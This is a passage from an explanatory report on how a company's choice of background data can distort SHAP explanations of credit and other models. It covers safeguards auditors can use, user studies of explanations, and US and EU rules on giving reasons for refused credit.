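Comparing pairs of columns would reveal this difference but can miss others. For f = x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), each feature gets a SHAP value of 1/3 if all three are independent. If x₃ is always the product of the other two, each gets zero, although every pair of columns still looks independent. Checking every combination of values soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no features already have 1,024 combinations.

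The average prediction would reveal the difference here. But in tests by Laberge and colleagues, misleading selections of rows also passed checks that compared only the model's outputs.

Woźnica and colleagues give an example with real data, using partial dependence curves. To draw such a curve, an analyst sets one feature to the same value in every row, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. The researchers trained a classifier to detect heart disease, then used an algorithm to alter the dataset so that the curve for one feature would change. The altered dataset had the same number of rows and nearly the same distribution in every column. The curve rose steadily with the original data but showed no clear trend with the altered data. Accumulated local effects, a related method that accounts for how features depend on each other, also gave a very different curve.

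The model's predictions for the original and altered data differed by 0.07 on average. Woźnica and colleagues regard the datasets as comparable. An auditor would probably notice a difference of that size if they could match each altered row with its original, but they cannot do this with only the altered rows. The example is relevant to SHAP because the height of a partial dependence curve at the case's own value is v for the coalition containing only that feature. Data that change the curve can therefore change the attributions too.

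### Letting the auditor draw the rows

The best safeguard is for the auditor to draw the background rows at random. The company numbers every row in the agreed population, the auditor picks from those numbers, and the company hands over the matching rows. A random sample reproduces the relationships among all the columns, apart from sampling noise, and the auditor can calculate a limit on that noise.

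If a model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, as probabilities do, a feature's attribution against a single background row must lie between −1 and 1. The attribution is a weighted average of the changes in output when the feature joins different coalitions, and each of those changes is between −1 and 1. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) calls the underlying property boundedness, meaning that an attribution always lies between the feature's smallest and largest contributions.

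With M background rows, the marginal attribution is the mean of M such numbers. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the mean of independent random numbers is likely to be from its expected value when each number lies in a known interval. For an interval of width 2, it gives

P(error ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−Mt²/2)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(2 ln 40 / M), or about √(7.38/M). The error of one attribution is below t with at least 95% probability. To cover ten features at once, the auditor can allow each a 0.5% chance of an error larger than t, which raises the 7.38 to 11.98.

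| Random rows | 95% limit for one feature | 95% limit for ten features at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

These limits hold for any model with outputs between 0 and 1, so they are usually much larger than the real error. In the loan example with four earlier applicants, income gets 0.35 against half the rows and zero against the other half. With 100 random rows from such a population, the usual 95% interval based on the spread of these values would be about ±0.034, an eighth of Hoeffding's limit. An auditor can also report this narrower interval, but it is an approximation and can be badly wrong when a few unusual rows strongly affect the result. For example, about 37% of random samples of 100 rows include no one from a group that makes up 1% of the population.

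The same limit applies to a gap between two groups if the auditor draws M independent pairs, each with one woman and one man, and averages the attributions over the pairs. With 1,000 pairs, a company could not credibly present an attribution of −0.20 for sex as sampling noise. An attribution of −0.05 would fall within the worst-case limit, so the auditor would need the narrower interval or more pairs.

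Hoeffding's limit applies only if the attribution against each row is exact, so any error from KernelSHAP's sampling of coalitions must be added to it. The limit also covers only one draw, so a company that can request a new sample whenever it dislikes the result can eventually get a favourable one by chance.

The company may also leave people off the numbered list, and a random sample drawn from the list can't include them. An auditor can compare the length of the list with the number of applications in other records, or look for applicants who should be on it, such as people who have complained. These checks will find large omissions more easily than small ones.

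### How far a changed background can move an attribution

Sometimes an auditor knows roughly how much two backgrounds differ, for example when a lender deletes 3% of its rows because customers have asked it to erase their data. The usual measure of this difference is the total variation distance, ε, the share of one distribution that would have to move to turn it into the other. In this example ε = 0.03, because the deleted rows' share moves to the rows that remain.

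Since a marginal attribution is a weighted average over rows, moving a share ε of the weight has the greatest effect when it goes from the rows with the lowest attribution to those with the highest, or the reverse. The change is therefore at most

ε × (highest attribution against any row − lowest attribution against any row)

If outputs lie between 0 and 1, the bracket is at most 2, so the attribution changes by at most 2ε. The lender's deletions can therefore change it by at most 0.06.

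An auditor who knows the attributions against each row can use their actual range instead of 2. In the two-feature credit score, the attribution to the customer's wages is −58.3 against the average payer and +25.0 against the average defaulter, a range of 83.3. Raising the share of payers from 20% to 50% is a change of ε = 0.3, so the attribution can move by at most 25. If everyone has their group's average finances, it moves by exactly that much, from +8.3 to −16.7.

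The same calculation shows how much of the background must change before an attribution can change sign. The attribution of +8.3 cannot become negative unless at least 8.3/83.3, or 10%, of the background changes. This agrees with the earlier finding that the sign changes when payers exceed 30%. This minimum is easy to report next to the attribution, and a customer can understand it without knowing how SHAP works.

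Total variation distance is less useful for comparing two samples of different people. If no row appears in both, ε is 1 and the limit of 2 does not rule out any difference. An auditor also cannot infer ε by comparing each column separately. In the example with f = x₁x₂, the distance is zero for each column but 0.5 for the joint distributions.

Baniecki and colleagues, who developed the compress-then-explain method discussed earlier, use a distance that remains informative when samples share no rows. This distance, called maximum mean discrepancy, compares smoothed versions of the two samples. They bound the change in v by this distance multiplied by the model's largest possible output. This bound cannot hold in general, because two widely scattered samples can have a very small distance even if they barely overlap, and a model could output 1 throughout the first and 0 throughout the second.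 A small distance is a reasonable sign that two backgrounds are similar, but it does not guarantee it.

### Reporting the range across rows

A feature's marginal attribution always falls within the range of its attributions against single background rows. So if all of those single-row attributions are positive, no selection or reweighting of those rows can make the marginal attribution negative. An auditor can therefore ask for this range, which requires no extra computation if the software computes the attributions row by row.

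In the credit example, SHAP assigns the customer's savings −16.7 when she is compared with the average payer and −3.3 when she is compared with the average defaulter. If everyone has their group's average finances, her savings lower her score relative to any mix of the two groups, while her wages can raise or lower it depending on the mix. A lender could safely tell her that her savings lowered her score relative to other customers, but would have to name the reference population before saying the same about her wages.

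The range also helps with sensitive features, which a company can hide by bringing their attributions close to zero, without changing the sign. For example, the earlier model subtracts 10 points from women with low incomes. When a low-income woman is compared with individual men, her sex gets an attribution between −10 and −5, so no selection of men can bring it closer to zero than −5. If the background may include women, the upper end of the range is zero, and the company can get any value from −10 to 0.

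One odd row can make the range very wide. Reporting the 5th and 95th percentiles and the share of rows on each side of zero gives a better idea of how selectively someone would have to choose rows to get a different result. The range also covers only the rows the auditor has, not invented or altered ones.

### Why these limits do not carry over to conditional SHAP

All three results rely on averaging over single rows, which fails for conditional SHAP because each row's weight depends on the known features.

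Sampling error can therefore be much larger. If an auditor draws 1,000 rows but only ten match the case on a known feature, only those ten determine that coalition's v. For an average of ten outputs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's 95% limit on the sampling error is 0.43.

A small change in the background can also have a large effect. If 1% of the rows match the case on a feature, changing only those rows can replace all the data used to compute v when that feature alone is known. The total variation distance between the old and new backgrounds is at most 0.01, but v for that coalition could move by almost 1. In a model with two features, this could change an attribution by nearly 0.5, far above the marginal limit of 0.02.

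Agreement among single rows doesn't rule out a misleading choice of data either. In the earlier example with f = x₁ and the case (1, 1), x₂ gets an attribution of exactly zero against every row, but its conditional attribution is +0.4 if the features have a correlation of 0.8, and −0.4 if the correlation is −0.8.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) gives conditions under which conditional attributions change smoothly as a model's parameters change: the model is smooth, the background distribution is sufficiently regular, and the method for estimating conditional averages is stable. According to the paper, these conditions can fail when the background is a finite dataset, as it is in practice, so smooth change is not guaranteed. An auditor who needs conditional values should ask how many rows support each coalition and repeat the calculation with different estimation methods.

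### Choosing the comparison before seeing the results

Random sampling prevents a company from picking the rows that suit it within a population, but the company could still choose which population to sample. Woźnica and colleagues recommend that the auditor specify exactly which data the explanation should use. Before anyone computes the attributions, the auditor should record the rule for including people, the dates, the number of rows, the encoding of each feature, and whether the calculation is marginal or conditional.

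The auditor or a regulator is in a better position than the company to choose the comparison population. A company has usually run SHAP many times while developing its model and may already know which population makes the model look best, so a promise it makes on the day of the audit proves little. For explanations to customers, a lender could commit to one rule for all refusals, such as comparing each person with everyone it accepted in the previous quarter. It would then be harder to choose a different comparison for a customer who seems likely to complain.

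A company can also commit to the rows themselves. Before the auditor picks any row numbers, the company publishes a cryptographic hash of each row, a short code that anyone with the row can recompute. If the company later alters a row that the auditor has picked, the code will no longer match. The company should add a secret random string to each row before hashing it, because otherwise outsiders could guess the contents of simple rows and check their guesses against the hashes. Hashes prevent the company from changing rows in response to the auditor's choice, but they cannot show that the original data were genuine.

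An auditor who uses several reference populations depends less on any one of them. Woźnica and colleagues suggest checking partial dependence curves on at least the training and test sets. This takes little effort, but if the same company prepared both sets, the curves may agree because both sets have the same omissions. Comparing populations that differ by design, such as accepted applicants and all applicants, is more informative.

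An auditor can go further by publishing marginal attributions against background groups that do not overlap. Readers can then calculate the result for any mixture of those groups. For example, the attribution to the customer's wages is 25 − 83.3p when a share p of the background are payers. The auditor still has to name the groups in advance and report all of them, because a long list of possible populations offers more opportunities to pick a favourable one.

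### Repeating the calculation

Based on their rerun experiments, Hwang and colleagues recommend treating a single SHAP explanation as one draw from a distribution. Repeated runs are a good way to detect a result that someone obtained by luck. For example, if savings outrank wages in one sample but in only a quarter of new samples, an auditor who reruns the explanation will soon see the difference.

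However, the new runs must draw from the full population, because rerunning the software on the rows a company supplied only reproduces the company's selection. If those rows are all women, the SHAP value for a woman's sex is exactly zero in every run, and an auditor who checked only stability would consider it the most reliable number in the explanation.

This limitation also applies to *RoSHAP* (2026), which repeatedly resamples the data (the bootstrap) and ranks features higher if their attributions are frequently non-zero, large and stable. The paper reports more stable interpretations on several kinds of data, and approximating the attributions with a normal distribution reduces the number of runs needed. The ranking should help an analyst ignore features that appear important by chance. But resampling cannot add back people the company has left out, and a feature whose attribution is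 zero in every run will rank low.

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaces each attribution with a range. The range shows how far the attribution could move if a few more training cases with unknown outcomes were added to the leaves of a decision tree, where the tree stores its predictions. If 20 of the 50 training cases in a leaf defaulted, the leaf predicts 0.40. Two more cases could lower this to 20/52, or about 0.38, if neither defaulted, or raise it to 22/52, about 0.42, if both did. The user chooses how many cases to add in total, and the method finds the allocations to leaves that give the lowest and highest attributions.

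These intervals show whether an attribution depends on a few training outcomes, which is useful for models fitted to small datasets. But the method keeps the background distribution fixed, so a misleading background can still produce a narrow interval. The range across background rows is more relevant for an auditor worried about the choice of rows.

### Changing how SHAP fills in absent features

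The survey by Baniecki and Biecek includes several methods meant to counter the disguised models described earlier by changing the rows on which SHAP runs the model. One samples absent values from the neighbourhood of the case. Another scores completed rows for abnormality and removes the most abnormal. A third uses knockoffs, artificial feature values that depend on one another and on the real features as real values would. Replacing some real values with their knockoffs therefore still gives a plausible row, which a disguised model is less likely to distinguish from real data.

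According to the survey, these methods made explanations more resistant to disguised models in experiments. They offer much less protection against selected data. The software has to learn from data what a plausible row looks like, so if the company supplies those data, the neighbourhoods and knockoffs will reflect its selection. An auditor should obtain a random sample before considering a more realistic way to fill in absent features.

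Lin and colleagues explain why conditional filling helps against disguised models. They prove that when a model with d features changes, the Euclidean distance between its old and new attributions is at most 2√d times the largest difference between the old and new outputs. For marginal SHAP, that largest difference is taken over all possible inputs, while for conditional SHAP it is taken only over inputs that can occur in the data. Two models that agree on all inputs that can occur must therefore get the same conditional attributions. This held in a test with two features that were identical in the data, consistent with the earlier comparison of f = x₁ and f = x₂.

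Conditional filling gives a weaker guarantee than marginal filling when the case itself changes slightly. For marginal SHAP, the limit on how much attributions can change depends on how quickly the model's output can change. For conditional SHAP, it also depends on how quickly the distribution of the absent features changes with the known ones, and in the test with two identical features this extra term made the limit infinite. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are often too conservative. They also found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, made attributions steadier under small changes to the case.

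An intermediate step in their work applies to a changed background, although neither of their main results does. It limits how much the attributions can change to 2√d times the largest change in v. If outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the background changes by ε, marginal v changes by at most ε, which gives the same limit of 2ε on the root-mean-square change per feature. Their work therefore supports the calculation for marginal SHAP, but it offers no way to recognise a background chosen to mislead.

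### Privacy and trade secrets

A company may have good reasons to give an auditor only a sample of its data, but the auditor can still choose the rows. Loan records contain details of people's finances, and in the audit scenario from Laberge and colleagues, privacy is one reason the company supplies only a sample. If the auditor chooses 1,000 row numbers, the company discloses no more people's records than if it had chosen 1,000 rows itself. A company that agrees to supply a sample therefore needs a reason other than privacy to insist on choosing the rows alone.

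The safeguards can reveal personal data. In a linear model such as the credit score, anyone who knows that the weight for wages is 5/3 and that the customer earns 40 can calculate from an attribution of −58.3 that the person in the background row earns 75. Publishing the highest and lowest attributions could therefore expose the finances of the people at the extremes. The auditor can examine the full range in private and publish percentiles, if each covers enough people.

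Attributions can also reveal who was in the training data. Baniecki and Biecek describe membership inference attacks, in which an outsider uses a model's explanations to work out whether it was trained on a particular person's record. If the model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, learning that a person's record was included would reveal their diagnosis.

Adding random noise to published attributions offers some privacy protection, and the limit based on total variation distance can be used to calculate how much noise is needed. Replacing one of M rows changes ε by at most 1/M, so a marginal attribution moves by at most 2/M. Under differential privacy, a standard that limits how much any one person's data can affect what is published, this figure determines the amount of noise. For ten features, 1,000 rows and a privacy parameter of 1, a common method adds noise with an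 average size of 0.02 to each attribution. That is well below the worst-case sampling error of 0.11, but it could still change the order of features with similar attributions. Each further explanation that uses the same rows weakens the protection, so the approach suits a single audit better than thousands of letters to customers.

An auditor who can query a model freely may also be able to copy it, which is a problem if the model is a trade secret. Eleven well-chosen queries are enough to copy a linear score with ten features. Companies can reasonably ask for a confidentiality agreement or a limit on queries. They could also have the auditor run the calculation on the company's own computers and take away only the attributions and summary figures. The auditor would choose the software and the row numbers, and could run some past applications through the model to check that it reproduces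 the decisions customers received.

Remote access is a weaker alternative. Baniecki and Biecek discuss a company that responds to requests for explanations by explaining a different, more acceptable model. Experiments showed that users would need an impractically large number of queries to detect this. An individual customer is even less likely to detect it, and the lender cannot give her other customers' records to check. But the lender can tell her which population it used, how many rows it drew and the model's average prediction for them, and it can keep the rows so that a regulator can repeat the calculation.

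## What happens when people rely on these explanations?

A lender that names its reference population gives the customer something to check. But many people who use SHAP see only a chart of a few features and must decide how much to rely on it. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-prevention company Feedzai, tested how eight versions of SHAP affect this decision.

### An experiment with eight versions

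Five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and about two-thirds of the group had used Shapley explanations before. Together they completed 3,735 case reviews from five datasets, which covered maternal health, consumer credit, home-equity loans, income and card fraud. For each case, they saw the model's risk score. Except in the control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions, along with short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

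Each participant saw several versions without knowing which was which, so the researchers could compare each person's decisions under one version with their decisions under another or with no explanation. They also adjusted for case difficulty and the participant's experience.

The table gives the results as odds ratios. In the first two columns of figures, a value above 1 means correct decisions or higher confidence were more likely than with no explanation. The last column compares each version with the average, because the control condition has no explanation to rate. The brackets show approximate 95% intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

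| Source of the absent features | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline of zeros | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) | 0.57 (0.46–0.70) |
| Fixed baseline of averages | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) | 1.17 (0.93–1.48) |
| Uniform: any value in a set range | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) | 0.79 (0.63–0.99) |
| Marginal | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) | 1.18 (0.94–1.49) |
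| Joint-marginal: each feature drawn separately | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) |
| Conditional | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) | 1.23 (0.98–1.54) |
| Counterfactual: a case altered to change the prediction | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) | 1.25 (0.97–1.61) |
| Filtered: only rows with certain predictions | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) | 0.68 (0.54–0.86) |

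No version reliably improved accuracy, but the intervals are wide. If people decide 80% of cases correctly without an explanation, the interval for marginal SHAP runs from 68% to 81%, which leaves little room for a benefit, while the interval for the joint-marginal version reaches 87%. The study had nine conditions, with only about 415 reviews in each if the researchers spread them evenly, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

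The evidence that explanations increase confidence is stronger for some versions than for others. The conditional and counterfactual versions and the baseline of averages all had odds ratios of about 1.58. If a third of decisions carried strong confidence without an explanation, an effect of that size would raise the share to 44%. The filtered version's interval only just excludes 1, which would mean no effect, and this is weak evidence when there are eight versions to compare. Marginal SHAP had no clear effect. The paper's abstract describes the increase in confidence as consistent. The estimates are consistent in direction, but several are too imprecise to show an effect.

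Oliveira e Silva and colleagues regard higher confidence without higher accuracy as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine. The warning is reasonable, but a more direct test would be whether explanations made participants accept more of the model's mistakes. Participants' accuracy fell steeply as the model's score moved further from the true outcome, with an odds ratio of 0.19 per unit of the study's error measure. This could happen because people mostly followed the score, or because some cases are hard for both people and models.

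The explanations participants saw were also often inaccurate. To produce them quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to predict the attributions, then compared the results with a slower KernelSHAP calculation of the same version. The two methods agreed on the most important feature about 80% of the time for marginal SHAP, but only 63% for conditional SHAP and 53% for the counterfactual version. These last two raised confidence the most, so participants often gained confidence from charts whose longest bar was the wrong one. It is hard to say how these versions would have performed with accurate attributions.

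### Clear explanations and good scores

Participants rated the joint-marginal version the clearest. This version draws a value for each absent feature separately, so it also breaks the correlations that marginal SHAP preserves and can create even less realistic combinations of values. Ratings of clarity are therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation relies on realistic comparisons.

The version with a baseline of zeros was the most confusing, and the median decision with it took about 16% longer than with no explanation (interval 7% to 26%). The researchers nonetheless conclude that the choice of version had no meaningful effect on review time. That conclusion fits most of the other versions better than this one.

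Researchers often judge explanations by metrics that need no human participants. A deletion test, for example, removes features in order of importance and measures how quickly the model's prediction becomes uncertain. Sparsity measures how concentrated the credit is on a few features. Each of the three versions that participants found confusing came first on at least one such metric: the baseline of zeros on the deletion test, the uniform version on stability under small changes to the case, and the filtered version on sparsity.

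An analysis of individual cases gave similar results. None of the usual metrics was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. Lower confidence is not necessarily a fault, since confidence did not track accuracy. But a bank cannot use a good score on these metrics as evidence that its staff or customers will understand the explanation.

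The result for the filtered version is the most relevant to the choice of reference population. This version is marginal SHAP with background rows taken only from cases whose predictions fall in a chosen range, such as accepted applicants. Merrick and Taly recommend a similar comparison for a refused borrower. Participants found the filtered version confusing, but every version used the same display, so they were not told which cases the explanation used for comparison. The same attributions might be clearer under a heading such as "compared with applicants we accepted".

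### Would readers notice a different comparison?

The analyst study cannot show whether people notice a change of reference population, because participants reviewed cases one at a time and could not go back, so they could not compare two explanations of the same case. A direct test would be to show people the same decision explained using two reference populations, with and without labels, and ask whom they thought the person had been compared with.

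Noticing would probably be difficult because the sentences on the screen, such as "Age value of 70 is high", don't name the comparison group. An age of 70 is high compared with the general population but not compared with men in their seventies. Participants could look up how each feature was distributed in the dataset, so an attentive one might have spotted a large attribution for an ordinary value. A customer with a refusal letter can't look this up. The experiment gives lenders no grounds to assume that customers will work out the comparison group themselves, so lenders should state it next to the reasons.

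An older experiment used if-then rules instead of SHAP values to test what happens when an explanation leaves out a feature that readers care about. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model that used race and gender to predict which defendants were too risky to release on bail. They then wrote three sets of rules to explain the model, each matching at least 97% of its predictions. Rules without race or gender could match the model this closely because other features were correlated with both. In the main test, 41 law students each saw either the model itself or one set of rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

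| What participants saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself, with race and gender | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and relevant criminal history | 10% |
| Rules without any of these features | 70% |
| Rules with relevant criminal history but no race or gender | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap between 9% and 88% is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Participants' written reasons also referred mainly to whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. The effect occurred even though the researchers had warned participants that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Six other participants could explore several explanations of the model, including separate rules for different races and genders, and only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to show that exploring explanations solves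 the problem.

The result matters for SHAP because people often see only the top few features. In the census example from Laberge and colleagues, selecting the background rows moved sex from first place to sixth. A chart of the top four features would then omit sex, even though the calculation still included it, and an auditor who reacted like the law students might approve the model.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

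The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, legislators in 1976 expected consumers to benefit from learning, for example, that they were refused because they had lived in an area for too short a time.

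The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The comment sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

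The comment lets a lender choose reasons from a credit score by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. There are two approved methods, one using the average for people at or just above the pass mark and the other using the average for all applicants. The lender can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either. When a score is a sum of points for separate factors, the shortfall on each factor is its marginal SHAP value with the sign reversed. The two approved methods are therefore SHAP explanations with different reference populations.

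The same customer can get different reasons depending on the data chosen for the explanation. In the earlier credit score example, the customer has wages of 40 and savings of 35. Suppose the approval threshold is 120, 20% of all applicants are payers, and applicants who only just pass average 54 in wages and 45 in savings.

| Comparison group | Attribution of wages | Attribution of savings | Main reason for refusal |
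|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | +8.3 | −6.0 | Savings |
| Applicants who just passed | −23.3 | −6.7 | Wages |

The lender could choose either method, and the comment does not require the notice to name the comparison group. A customer whose letter mentions only savings would not learn that, compared with people who just qualified, her wages were the larger obstacle. In this example, a comparison with defaulters alone would also produce "savings" as the only reason, though it is not one of the two approved methods.

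The rules require reasons based on a credit score to relate only to factors the system scored. But conditional SHAP can assign a nonzero value to a feature the model ignores, so a lender that used it without checking for such features could send a customer a reason that breaks the rule.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

The leading case in the European Union is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. According to the judgment, the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Austrian court therefore asked the CJEU whether she had a right to check that an explanation was true.

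The CJEU held that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data when a decision based solely on automated processing significantly affects them. A complex formula is not enough, because the person has to understand the decision well enough to contest it.

The CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. SHAP does not provide this information. Such a statement depends on the model, the threshold and the customer's own data, so the company cannot change it by picking another reference population. The company can still choose which change to mention, such as a large rise in savings when a smaller rise in wages would also be enough.

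An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over 12 months, so that the customer could verify the explanation. Such a list contains other people's data, as a SHAP background does. The CJEU ruled that a company which objects to disclosing third-party data or trade secrets must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A regulator may therefore be able to inspect background rows that the customer never receives. The Court's summary of the ruling does not mention any duty to tell the customer which population those rows represent.

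The EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) adds a separate right for people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems. They can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to the leasing industry association Leaseurope.

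It is unclear whether lenders already have to comply with Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed much of the Act's high-risk regime, but the provisions it did not postpone apply from the original date, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 86 is a right for individuals, but it depends on a system's high-risk status, so a lender should check the amended text before assuming the right has been delayed.

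The wording of the right does not mention a reference population. A customer could argue that an explanation is not "clear and meaningful" if she cannot tell whom the lender compared her with. The lender could reply that the reference population is part of the explanation method, not one of the "main elements of the decision".
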